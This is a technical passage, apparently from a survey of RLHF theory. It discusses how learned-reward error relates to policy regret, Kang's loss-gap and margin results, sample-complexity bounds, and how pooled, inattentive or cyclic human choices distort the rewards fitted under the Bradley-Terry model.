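| 10 | 95.7% | 1.60 |

The last regret is above 1 because the developer loses true reward and also incurs a penalty for moving so far from the reference policy. Best-of-$N$ sampling has the same weakness. It returns the bad response 1.6% of the time with 16 samples and 63% with 1,000.

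This pattern is general. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the reward after alignment falls further from the ideal as the reward error grows and as the KL penalty shrinks. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates two causes: the reward model's error on its own training distribution, and a coverage coefficient that measures how far the trained policy has moved from that distribution. A short calculation shows how they combine. Let $h$ be the error of the learned reward, with both rewards centred. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

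$$\big|\mathbb E_{\pi}[h]\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big)^2\Big]}\ \sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[h^2]}.$$

In the example, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.063. The first factor is 1.001 for the policy tilted at $\eta=1$, so the learned reward overestimates that policy's value by at most 0.063. For a policy that always writes the bad response, the factor is 31.6 and the bound is 2.0, which is almost exactly the true overestimate.

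Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if a reward model's expected test error is low enough, even the worst-case regret is low. But they also prove that for any fixed level of expected error, however small, there are realistic data distributions that allow low error together with high regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch. They attribute most of the problem to the distribution shift caused by optimising a policy.

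The example has both features. If the bad response becomes a thousand times rarer, the excess loss falls to less than a millionth of a nat, while temperature-zero regret stays at 1. But if the bad response's probability stays at 0.001, a small enough excess loss rules out the mistake. A reward that ranks the bad response first, or level with the good one, gives the good response at most a 50% chance of winning. The closest such prediction to the true 73.1% is 50%, which adds $0.693-0.582=0.111$ nats to the loss on each mixed pair. Any reward with an excess loss below $0.002\times0.111=0.00022$ therefore ranks the good response first.

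Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from a reference policy, as RLHF does. The penalty gives some protection. If rewards are bounded and $\eta$ is fixed, tilting can multiply a response's probability only by a limited factor, so a rare enough response stays rare. But the safe value of $\eta$ depends on the size of the error. If the learned reward scored the bad response 10 higher than the good one, the policy tilted at $\eta=1$ would already pick it 95.7% of the time, even though the excess loss would be only 0.013.

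### When the errors have no upper limit

If rewards are unbounded, even a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't protect against errors in the learned reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that when these errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can obtain an enormous learned reward while staying close to the reference policy and gaining no true reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under an exponential distribution.

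Suppose a learned reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$ under the reference policy, for $t\ge1$. A new policy follows the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise samples only responses with learned reward above a million. Such responses have reference probability $10^{-12}$, so the KL divergence is at most $0.001\times\log(10^{12})\approx0.028$. The average learned reward still rises by about 2,000, but the true reward need not rise if those high scores are errors.

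Training may not find such a policy. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the danger is greater when a developer adjusts the penalty to keep the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The policy can then raise its learned reward at the same KL divergence by exploiting errors more severely but less often. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making rare responses much more common. At any fixed limit on this divergence, the average reward stays finite even if the tails are heavier than exponential, as long as they fall faster than any power.

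### Kang's minimum loss for a wrong choice

Kang gives conditions under which a small excess loss implies no temperature-zero regret. The rewards must satisfy the premises of the recovery theorem, the class must be compact, and there must be a best-response margin. This margin is a number $\Delta>0$ such that, for every reward in the class and almost every prompt, the best supported response beats every other supported response by at least $\Delta$. It must hold for the whole class because any member might be the true reward.

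A small enough change in the reward does not alter which response has the highest reward. If two rewards differ by at most $d$ at every supported response, then a response that leads by $\Delta$ under one leads by at least $\Delta-2d$ under the other, so it has the highest reward under both as long as $d<\Delta/2$.

Because the class is compact, finitely many balls of radius $\Delta/8$ cover it, and all the rewards in a ball have the same top response for almost every prompt. There are therefore finitely many selectors (rules that assign a top response to each prompt). Any two that differ do so on a positive share of prompts, and the smallest of these shares, $\delta$, is positive because there are finitely many pairs. A wrong selector loses at least $\Delta$ on each prompt where it differs from the right one, so regret is either zero or at least $\Delta\delta$.

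Next, Kang considers all pairs of a true reward and a candidate with positive regret. These pairs form a compact set on which the candidate's excess loss is continuous, so the excess loss attains a minimum. If that minimum were zero, then by the recovery theorem the candidate would equal the true reward, which has no regret. The minimum is therefore some $\gamma>0$, so every reward in the class that picks wrong responses on a positive share of prompts has an excess loss of at least $\gamma$.

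This proof shows that $\gamma$ exists but gives no way to calculate it. For finitely many prompts and responses, the argument from the rare response does give a number. Suppose a prompt has probability $q$, its best response is $a$, and the learned reward instead picks $b$, which is worse by at least $\Delta$. With slates of two, the excess loss is at least

$$2q\,\pi_0(a)\,\pi_0(b)\,\big[\log 2-H(\Delta)\big],$$

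where $H(\Delta)$ is the lowest achievable loss on a pair with a true gap of $\Delta$. Taking the smallest such value over all prompts and wrong responses gives a valid loss gap, but it can be extremely small. If the support includes a 200-token response with probability $10^{-87}$, the guaranteed gap is below $10^{-87}$.

### From a loss gap to fast learning

With a loss gap of $\gamma$, the learner only needs enough data to tell rewards with zero excess loss from those with an excess loss of $\gamma$ or more, not enough to estimate the reward exactly. Suppose that, for every reward in the class, the average loss on $n$ recorded choices is within $\gamma/4$ of the expected loss. The fitted reward has a training loss no higher than the true reward's, so its excess loss is at most $\gamma/2$. Because this is less than $\gamma$, the fitted reward's top responses must be right.

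The probability that the average loss strays further than this falls exponentially with $n$. Kang first bounds it for one reward, then for a finite set of rewards close to every member of the class. If $N$ is the size of that set and all rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the expected temperature-zero regret is at most

$$2\Delta_{\max}N e^{-cn},\qquad c=\frac{\gamma^2}{128(\log K+2B)^2},$$

where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss from one wrong choice. To bring regret below $\varepsilon$, the learner needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Each further tenfold reduction in the target costs the same number of extra comparisons.

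Kang also covers the online procedure, in which each slate comes from the latest tilted policy. Tilting lowers a slate's probability by at most a bounded factor, so a wrong selector still has an excess loss of at least $e^{-2\eta BK}\gamma$ on these slates. The probability of choosing a wrong selector therefore still falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so total expected regret stays below a fixed bound however long the procedure runs. When the comparisons are pairs, online direct preference optimisation has the same guarantee if it minimises its loss exactly over the matching class of policies.

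The constants can be very pessimistic. In the rare-response example, suppose the class contains only the true reward and the one that reverses the gap. This class meets all of Kang's conditions, with $\Delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.0009$. Kang's bound requires about 6.5 billion comparisons to bring expected regret below 0.01, but a direct calculation shows that about 20,400 are enough. The fit goes wrong only if the bad response wins at least half of its comparisons with the good one, and by a standard Chernoff bound the probability of this is at most $e^{-0.000226n}$. Kang's general bound requires so many more comparisons because its rate depends on the square of the loss gap.

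For data collected online, the bound multiplies the loss gap by a small factor before squaring it. With $\eta=1$, $B=2$ and $K=2$, this factor is $e^{-8}$, which makes the guaranteed rate about nine million times smaller than for data from the reference policy. Online data need not be that much worse in practice, so the bound does not help a developer choose between the two sources of data.

### What the best-response margin demands

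If the reward is continuous, responses close enough to the best one have rewards within $\Delta$ of its reward. Under the margin condition, no other supported response has a reward that close, so the best response has a neighbourhood that contains no other supported response. Since the best response is itself in the support, the reference policy must produce it with positive probability.

The uniform policy on the numbers from 0 to 1 fails this test. With a true reward of $\frac{1}{12}-(a-0.5)^2$, the response 0.5 is best, but 0.501 is almost as good. For a margin of 0.01, the reference policy would have to produce 0.5 exactly with positive probability and nothing else within 0.1 of it. A reference policy for a robot that chooses among continuous motor commands will rarely meet such a condition.

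For text, every supported response is already isolated from the others, and Kang intends the condition for discrete responses of this kind. However, an excellent answer usually has a near-copy that differs by a comma, and a language model with unrestricted sampling can produce both. A margin of 0.27 requires people to prefer the best answer to every such near-copy at least 57% of the time. Kang defends the premise by considering only differences that matter to users. That is reasonable for a short list of distinct candidates, but hard to reconcile with a support that contains every string up to some length.

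Requiring every reward in the class to have the margin is a strict condition. Suppose two rewards in the class pick different responses on a positive share of prompts, and that one can move continuously from the first to the second without leaving the class. Each step smaller than $\Delta/2$ leaves the top responses unchanged, so the two rewards must pick the same responses, which is a contradiction. A linear class whose weights can take any value in a box or a ball can therefore satisfy the premise only if all its rewards already agree on the best response to almost every prompt, in which case there is nothing to learn. The same holds for a neural network whose parameters vary freely over such a set, if its rewards change continuously with them. The theorem is useful only for classes made up of separate pieces, such as a finite list of rewards.

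A weaker premise suffices when there are finitely many prompts and responses. The explicit bound above uses a margin only for the true reward, and the rest of Kang's argument requires only that the class be compact. Regret still falls exponentially under the weaker premise, but the rate depends on which reward is true.

Even with infinitely many prompts, regret can stay small when there are a few near-ties. Suppose the learned reward gaps are always within $e$ of the true ones. The learner can choose wrongly only where a rival response is within $e$ of the best, and then it loses at most $e$. If the gap between the best two responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, an error of 0.1 affects at most 10% of prompts and the learner loses at most 0.1 on each, so regret is at most 0.01. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that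 if the share of prompts with a gap below $u$ shrinks like $u^\alpha$, regret shrinks like the estimation error raised to the power $1+\alpha$. Fewer near-ties mean a larger $\alpha$, and in the extreme case of a strict margin, the rate can become exponential.

### The simulation

Kang tested the prediction on a small simulated problem. Each prompt is a list of five numbers, there are six possible responses, and the true reward is a bilinear function of prompt and response with 25 weights between 0 and 1. To get a margin, Kang drew a fixed bank of 20,000 prompts and tried random problems until the best response led by at least 0.2 on every prompt in the bank. The 47th problem met this condition, with a smallest lead of 0.2703 and an average lead of 1.90.

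In the offline experiment, the reference policy drew pairs uniformly from the six responses, and simulated people chose by the Bradley-Terry model. Kang repeated this 200 times and compared two curves for the average regret between 100 and 1,000 comparisons:

| Curve | Fitted form | $R^2$ of log regret | Typical error in log regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | $0.000181\,e^{-0.00482n}$ | 0.875 | 0.478 |
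| Inverse decay | $0.00606/n$ | 0.656 | 0.793 |

The exponential curve clearly fits better, but it describes a stage when the learner was already making very few mistakes. At 100 comparisons, the curve gives an average regret of 0.0001. Since every wrong choice has a regret of at least 0.27, the learner was picking the wrong response on fewer than one prompt in 2,000. By 1,000 comparisons, the learner had probably stopped making mistakes in most repeats, so the average depends on the few repeats where it still made them. The comparison of fits also leaves out other shapes, such as a curve proportional to $1/n^2$. Between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, that curve would fall 100-fold and the fitted exponential falls about 77-fold, so the two might be hard to tell apart.

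Kang points out that the experiment does not satisfy the theorem's premises. The true reward has a margin, but the fitted class does not, because setting all 25 weights to zero is allowed and makes every response tie. The numerical optimiser also finds only an approximate minimum. Because the problem has finitely many prompts and responses, the weaker premise explains why regret should eventually fall exponentially, but not how fast. The explicit bound guarantees a loss gap of only $2.5\times10^{-8}$, which would put Kang's rate below $10^{-16}$ per comparison, whereas the fitted rate was 0.0048. The true gap must be far larger than the bound, because all prompts share the same 25 weights and a change to the weights that spoils one prompt also worsens the fit on many others.

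The online experiment used 200 rounds, with 50 runs for each of $\eta=1$, 2 and 3. Regret per round was close to zero well before round 100, and cumulative regret levelled off at about that point, although the policies kept sampling at random.

### Why the two results do not conflict

Kang proves that a small enough loss guarantees the right choice. Fluri and colleagues prove that no fixed error level does so for every data distribution. The two results choose things in a different order. Kang fixes the prompts, the reference policy and the model class, and then finds a loss gap that works for them:

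$$\text{for every setting there is a }\gamma>0\text{ such that excess loss below }\gamma\text{ implies zero regret.}$$

Fluri and colleagues fix the error first and then look for a distribution that makes it harmful:

$$\text{for every error level }\varepsilon>0\text{ there is a setting with error at most }\varepsilon\text{ and high regret.}$$

The rare response satisfies both statements. In the table, its reference probability varies while the true and learned gaps stay fixed. The last column uses the class of two rewards and the Chernoff bound.

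| Probability of the bad response | Excess loss of the wrong reward | Excess loss that rules out a wrong choice | Comparisons sufficient for expected regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | below 0.020 | 224 |
| 0.01 | 0.0091 | below 0.0022 | 2,050 |
| 0.001 | 0.00092 | below 0.00022 | 20,400 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000092 | below 0.00000022 | 20 million |

Each row has a positive threshold, as Kang's result requires, but no single threshold works for every row, because the wrong reward's excess loss can be arbitrarily small across rows. Mohri and Zhong's proof also sets the loss level first and then picks the pair of responses.

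A developer therefore cannot certify a reward model from its held-out loss alone. An excess of 0.001 nats is safe in the first two rows of the table and unsafe in the last two. To tell which case applies, the developer needs to know how rare a response the final system might select.

### How much data different goals need

Kang's exponential rate concerns only the top response. Pukdee and colleagues ask how many comparisons a learner needs to rank pairs correctly in general. Let $k$ be any gap size, $\lambda$ the connectivity degree (how well the comparisons link the responses on which the developer tests the reward), and $\text{Comp}$ a term that grows with the richness of the model class and shrinks with the amount of data. The share of test pairs in the right order is then at least

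$$\Pr(\text{true gap}\ge k)\;-\;\frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}}{k^2\lambda}$$

for some constant $D$. An error can reverse a pair only if it is at least as large as the true gap, and by Markov's inequality errors that large are rare when the mean-square error is small.

The required sample size is more sensitive to $k$ than to $\lambda$. $\text{Comp}$ typically falls like $1/\sqrt n$. Offsetting a halved $\lambda$ then takes four times as much data, and offsetting a halved $k$ takes sixteen times as much. These figures come from the bound, so actual learners may need less data.

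To isolate the effect of the gaps, Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on two versions of the same synthetic reward over 16 items. One kept the original scores, and the other kept their order but spaced them evenly, 0.125 apart. When data were scarce, networks trained on the evenly spaced version were much more accurate, mainly on the pairs whose original gaps were smallest. The advantage faded as the data grew. Learning the sizes of the gaps took a lot of data. In a related test where choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, 1,024 times as much data reduced the typical error in the reward only from 0.24 to 0.10.

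A KL-tilted policy needs those sizes. Wu and colleagues prove that fitting the reward and tilting by it, with no further precautions, brings KL-regularised regret below $\varepsilon$ with a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite, realisable class of $N$ rewards, it is enough to have

$$n\ \ge\ 6\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

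comparisons, where $C$ measures how well the data cover the reference policy's pairs and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. With $\eta=1$, $C=1$, a million candidate rewards, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this comes to about 203,000. Raising $\eta$ to 5 multiplies it by almost 15,000.

The $1/\varepsilon$ comes from the shape of the objective near its maximum. If the learned reward has a small error $h$, KL-regularised regret is approximately $\frac{\eta}{2}$ times the variance of $h$ under the best policy. Errors in estimated gaps typically shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so their variance and the regret shrink like $1/n$. In the online version, the regret of round $t$ is roughly proportional to $1/t$, so total regret grows logarithmically. The sum of $1/t$ is 7.5 after a thousand rounds and only 14.4 after a million, but it grows without bound, whereas Kang's total for temperature-zero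 regret stays bounded.

Earlier methods added a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses to encourage the learner to try them, or subtracted a penalty when the dataset was fixed. Wu and colleagues show that neither is necessary for these rates, because tilting never makes a supported response too rare to reappear. In their simulations, learning without a bonus led to slightly more regret than learning with one, but regret grew in much the same way.

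Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, show when the $1/n$ rate is the best possible. Their learner sees noisy rewards instead of choices, for $S$ prompts with $A$ responses each, and $C$ now limits how much more probable the best policy makes any response than the reference policy does. Apart from logarithmic factors, the lowest worst-case regret is

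$$\frac{\eta SAC}{n}\ \text{ if }\ \eta\le\sqrt{\frac{n}{SAC}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\ \text{ if }\eta\text{ is larger.}$$

If $SAC$ is 10,000 and there are a million records, regret is about $0.01\eta$ when $\eta$ is below 10 and about 0.1 for any larger $\eta$.

Even for very large $\eta$, when the tilted policy almost always picks the top response, the worst-case rate is $1/\sqrt n$ rather than Kang's exponential rate. This is because the true reward in the worst case may depend on the amount of data. For every $n$, some reward has a gap of about $1/\sqrt n$ between its best two responses, which is too small to detect from $n$ records. Kang fixes the margin before the data grow, so every gap eventually becomes easy to detect.

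All of these guarantees except the general results of Fluri and colleagues and the bounds on reward shift assume that the true reward belongs to the model class, or that the learner can estimate each response's reward separately. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) drops that assumption and proves a lower bound for every possible learner. If the best reward in the class $\mathcal F$ has approximation error $\varepsilon$ and the coverage coefficient is $C$, then for some true reward the learner has a substantial chance of regret of order

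$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon}+R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\mathcal F|}{n}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. More data shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. Even a learner that may return a reward outside the class cannot avoid it.

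## If people do not choose as the model assumes

The recovery theorem assumes that people choose by the multinomial-logit formula applied to the true reward. If no reward reproduces people's choice probabilities, the loss stays above its floor however large the model is, which shows that the assumption is wrong. Other violations cannot be detected from the loss, because some reward fits every choice probability exactly but is not the quantity the developer wanted to measure.

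### Choices that no reward can fit

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common. Each response wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting reward scores all three equally. It predicts 50% for every pair and has an expected loss of 0.693 nats. Predicting the true 70% would give the lowest possible expected loss, 0.611 nats, which is 0.082 nats lower.

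Log odds expose the problem directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model they are reward differences, which cancel around a triangle:

$$[R(A)-R(B)]+[R(B)-R(C)]+[R(C)-R(A)]=0.$$

In the cycle, each log odds is $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, and the three add up to 2.54. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the general result that when comparisons link all the responses, some reward exactly fits the choice probabilities if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle in the comparison graph.

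The check can fail even if the majorities agree on a ranking. In Xing's example, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C (log odds of 0.4 each), and B wins 88% of its comparisons with C (log odds of 2). The log odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to $0.4+2-0.4=2$ rather than 0, so no reward fits exactly. The best fit is 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first even though most people prefer A to B and A to C.

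People who agree completely about the reward can also fail the check if some choose more carefully than others. Suppose everyone assigns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C, but half the labelers choose with log odds of twice the reward gap and the other half choose at random. Together they pick A over B and B over C 69% of the time, and A over C 74% of the time. The log odds are 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05, but the last should be 1.60, the sum of the other two. The misfit is mild, since the best fit keeps the right order and its loss is only 0.0035 nats above the floor.

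Slates of three or more allow a different check, because under the formula the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is in the slate. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, and the developer adds a near-copy of B. Half the people may still pick A while the rest split evenly between B and its copy, which raises the odds of A against B from 1 to 2. A developer who always uses slates of three can compare the odds of A against B in slates where the third response is the copy and in slates where it is something unrelated.

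Both checks need repeated choices among the same responses. A dataset with one pair per prompt has no triangles and no third options, so it would pass both checks no matter how people chose.

Xing applied the cycle check to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. He treated each model as a single item and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The part of the log odds that no reward can represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. Noise would rarely produce so large a share ($p=0.008$), but the misfit is small. After a correction for noise, it increases the loss by about 0.0009 nats per comparison, roughly a ninetieth of the loss in the 70% cycle. Xing cautions that combining votes from many prompts and people can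 itself create cycles. Averaging over prompts could also hide cycles among the responses to a single prompt.

### What the best fit recovers instead

When no reward fits exactly, training still converges to the best fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that this fit is a KL projection, meaning that of all the choice probabilities a reward could produce, it gives those with the smallest average KL divergence from the real ones on the pairs that people compare.

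To test this, they altered synthetic choice probabilities so that no reward could fit them exactly, but kept the best-fitting reward the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward had a typical error of about 0.1 or less on both the original and the altered data. But the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points on the altered data, compared with 2.8 on the original.

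The projection depends on how often people compare each pair. If the true reward were in the model class, these frequencies would affect only how quickly the learner finds it. In the 70% cycle, suppose people compare A with B in 45% of slates, B with C in 45%, and C with A in only 10%. The best fit then puts A 0.44 above B and B 0.44 above C, so A ranks first even though it loses to C 70% of the time. If A and B were the rare pair instead, B would rank first.

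For pairs drawn independently from the reference policy, a simple rule gives the order of the fitted rewards. Suppose each response has its own adjustable reward. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-[R(a)-R(b)]}}=\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,P(a\text{ beats }b),$$

where a response drawn against a copy of itself counts as half a win. The right-hand side is the rate at which $a$ beats a random response from the reference policy. The left-hand side increases with $R(a)$, so a response with a higher win rate gets a higher reward. In Xing's example with a uniform reference policy, A's win rate is 57% and B's is 59%, because B gains so much from its comparisons with C.

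### A perfect fit to the wrong quantity

Pukdee and colleagues also work out exactly when a reward can fit pairwise data. For a given prompt, let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a record has $a$ as the winner and $b$ as the loser. A reward fits perfectly if and only if there is a positive function $h$ such that

$$\frac{P(a,b)}{P(b,a)}=\frac{h(a)}{h(b)}$$

for every compared pair. The reward is then $\log h$. When winners and losers come from independent sources, with probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$, this reward is $\log(p_+/p_-)$.

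So a perfect fit doesn't require anyone to have stated a preference. Suppose a developer makes synthetic comparisons by labelling a strong model's response the winner and a weak model's response the loser. The strong model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the weak model writes A 20% of the time and B 80%. The fitted rewards are $\log 3=1.10$ for A and $\log 0.5=-0.69$ for B, and they predict the labels as well as any model could. These rewards measure how strongly each response suggests that the strong model wrote it, which may or may not correspond to its quality.

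Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence between winner and loser as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit. Such dependence arises, for example, when the winner is an edited version of the loser. The sign is not conclusive, because choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model also create some dependence.

A more common problem is that nobody knows how noisy people's choices are. Let $V$ be the reward the developer wants, and suppose people choose each response with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta V)$, where $\beta$ measures how consistent they are and $1/\beta$ is the choice temperature. A perfect fit then recovers $\beta V$. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three responses with $\beta=1$ give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with $\beta=0.5$, so the developer cannot determine $V$ from the data without knowing $\beta$.

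Scaling the reward by $\beta$ doesn't change which response is best, but it does change the KL-tilted policy. Tuning $\eta$ on the final policy can correct the scale if $\beta$ is the same everywhere, but no single $\eta$ works if $\beta$ varies between prompts. Suppose labelers judge jokes with $\beta=1$ and long proofs with $\beta=0.2$, and on one prompt of each kind the true reward of the better of two responses is 2 higher. The fitted gaps are 2 for the jokes and 0.4 for the proofs. With equal reference probabilities and $\eta=1$, the tilted policy produces the better joke 88% of the time but the better proof only 60%.

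### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose one third of people prefer A to B by 6 and the other two thirds prefer B to A by 1.5. The mean reward favours A by $\frac13\times6-\frac23\times1.5=1$. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the share of all choices that go to A is

$$\tfrac13\times0.998+\tfrac23\times0.182=0.454.$$

A reward that puts B ahead by 0.18 gives exactly this probability. It has the lowest possible loss but gets the sign of the mean wrong. The people who prefer A already choose it almost every time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. If they preferred A by 12 instead of 6, the mean would favour A by 3, but the fitted reward would still favour B by 0.18.

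A better algorithm could not recover the mean from these choices, because the data would look the same if everyone preferred B by 0.18, in which case the mean would favour B.

The mean may also be the wrong target. The formula measures each person's reward by how consistently they choose, so a reward gap of 6 could mean that someone cares a great deal or that they rarely make mistakes. Averaging these rewards across people assumes that equal consistency means equal strength of feeling, which choices alone cannot establish.

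Disagreement between people is one kind of hidden context, which *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell) defines as anything that affects the choices but is missing from the data. Other examples include seemingly irrational judgments and datasets that combine labels made under different criteria. The paper proves that standard preference learning aggregates over hidden context by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many alternatives they beat, totalled across voters. The win-rate rule above is a version that weights alternatives by how often the reference policy produces them.

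Under this rule, an unrelated response can change which of two others ranks higher, even if nobody's preference between those two changes. With a response C added to the example, the minority scores A, C and B at 6, 3 and 0, and the majority scores B, A and C at 1.5, 0 and −1.5. A beats C 86% of the time, and B beats C 65%. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the fit ranks B above A if C makes up less than about 18% of its responses, and A above B if C makes up more. When all three are equally common, the fit scores A 0.18 higher than B.

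With three responses, the data at least show that something is wrong, because the log odds around the triangle add up to −1.4 instead of 0. This check is impossible with only A and B.

The FAR.AI talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* points out that the fitted order matches the underlying utilities only in some settings, and that labelers have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result. In the three-response example, a labeler who wants A to beat B could choose C over B every time, even if they prefer B, because this lowers B's win rate. Mohri and Zhong cite Gölz and colleagues (2026), who find that direct preference optimisation behaves like a Borda count and can therefore serve a diverse population badly.

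### Limited attention and default tendencies

Labelers may also fail to notice what matters. Xing models this by letting both attention and bias vary from pair to pair:

$$\log\frac{P(a\text{ beats }b)}{P(b\text{ beats }a)}=u_{ab}+\beta_{ab}\,[V(a)-V(b)].$$

Here $V$ is how a person would value a response after considering all the relevant information. The attention multiplier $\beta_{ab}\ge0$ is small when the important difference is hard to detect. The default $u_{ab}$ represents tendencies unrelated to $V$, such as picking whichever response comes first. The formula draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. Xing uses the formula as a simplified model and does not derive it in full.

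In this model, a near-even split can come from a small difference in value or from inattention to a large one. If 52% of people choose A over B, the log odds are 0.08. A may be better by 0.08, with every labeler fully attentive. Or A may be better by 4, perhaps because B contains a subtle but dangerous error, with an attention multiplier of only 0.02. A reward model learns a gap of 0.08 in both cases.

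Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. Take any values $V$ and any attention multipliers, and set each default to

$$u_{ab}=\log\frac{P(a\text{ beats }b)}{P(b\text{ beats }a)}-\beta_{ab}\,[V(a)-V(b)].$$

The model then reproduces the choices exactly, even if $V$ reverses the true ranking. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because the choices still don't determine how far apart the values are. If no comparison is an exact tie, any values that agree with the majority on every pair fit the choices, with $\beta_{ab}$ equal to the log odds divided by the difference in value.

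Some biases in people's choices pass every check on the formula. Suppose A, B and C have values 2, 1 and 0, but B has a confident tone that people like, so they choose exactly as if the values were 2, 3 and 0. The log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A still sum to zero, and adding a third option does not change the odds between the other two. The recovery theorem correctly returns 2, 3 and 0, after centring. This is the reward that describes people's choices, and it ranks B first because of its tone.

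When people pay less attention, the developer needs more choices to learn their preferences, even if the developer knows how low the attention is and there are no defaults. Suppose the attention multiplier is 0.02 and the developer wants to tell whether A is better than B by 4 or worse by 4, with at most a 5% chance of error. This takes at least 507 choices by Xing's bound. Halving the attention multiplier roughly quadruples this number.

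### Data that can separate the explanations

Recording who made each choice is the most direct remedy for pooling. In the example with two groups, one group picks A 99.8% of the time and the other 18%, so a few dozen choices per person would tell them apart. The developer could then decide openly whether to follow the majority, take a mean or serve each group separately. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) takes the last approach, because averaging over people gives inaccurate rewards for subgroups.

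When choices are anonymous, it can help to show people more than two responses at a time. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of preferences in a population, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also criticises the reliance on binary comparisons, and its subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences".

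People's choices between pairs of responses do not determine how they choose among three. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. But when people choose from all three responses, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second population does.

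For three responses, slates of two and three together reveal how common each ranking is. Anyone who prefers A to B but does not pick A from all three must rank C first, so

$$\text{share ranking C, A, B}=P(A\text{ chosen from }A,B)-P(A\text{ chosen from }A,B,C).$$

The same subtraction gives the other five shares, assuming that people's rankings don't depend on the slate. The shares don't measure how strongly anyone feels.

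Varying how people see the responses can isolate some defaults. If people favour whichever response comes first, swapping the order reverses the sign of this default, so averaging the log odds from the two orders removes it. Averaging does not remove a preference for a confident tone, because the tone stays with the response in both orders. Giving labelers more time or expert help may raise their attention. If a near-even split then becomes lopsided, the responses were probably not close in value. Xing proposes experiments of this kind, along with measurements such as response times.

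### Personalised rewards and user diversity

If every record names the person who chose, the developer can fit a separate reward for each user. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies a model in which a fixed, finite set of users share a list of learned features $\phi$ but weight them differently:

$$R_i(x,a)=\lambda_i\cdot\phi(x,a).$$

Zero excess loss identifies every user's centred reward on the support. The proof is the same as for a single reward, with each prompt replaced by a prompt-user pair, and it holds even if all users have the same tastes.

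The paper's main claim, however, is about diversity. Roughly, Kang's condition requires that any change to the shared features that could alter someone's best response also affects the existing users' rewards. Kang claims that total temperature-zero regret stays bounded however long the learner runs if this condition holds, and grows at least logarithmically if it fails.

But under the paper's own compactness and margin premises, the condition cannot fail. If it did, there would be a sequence of true models and rivals whose user weights get ever closer, while the rivals' regret stays above some fixed positive level. For user $i$, with the rival's weights and centred features marked by a prime, the error in the reward is

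$$\lambda_i\cdot(\phi'-\phi)+(\lambda_i'-\lambda_i)\cdot\phi'.$$

The mean square of the first term goes to zero because we assumed the condition fails. The second term goes to zero because the weights converge. So the average squared error in the rewards goes to zero, and so does the excess loss. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a true model and a rival with zero excess loss, so the rival has zero regret. But the margin premise makes regret continuous, so the limiting rival must still have positive regret, which is a contradiction.

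A lemma in the paper's appendix also implies that diversity is automatic, though Kang doesn't draw this conclusion. Without assuming diversity, the lemma establishes the same kind of loss gap as for a single reward, and a theorem in the paper proves that such a gap is equivalent to the diversity condition. The bounded-regret result therefore needs no separate diversity assumption, and the logarithmic lower bound doesn't apply to any class that meets the premises.

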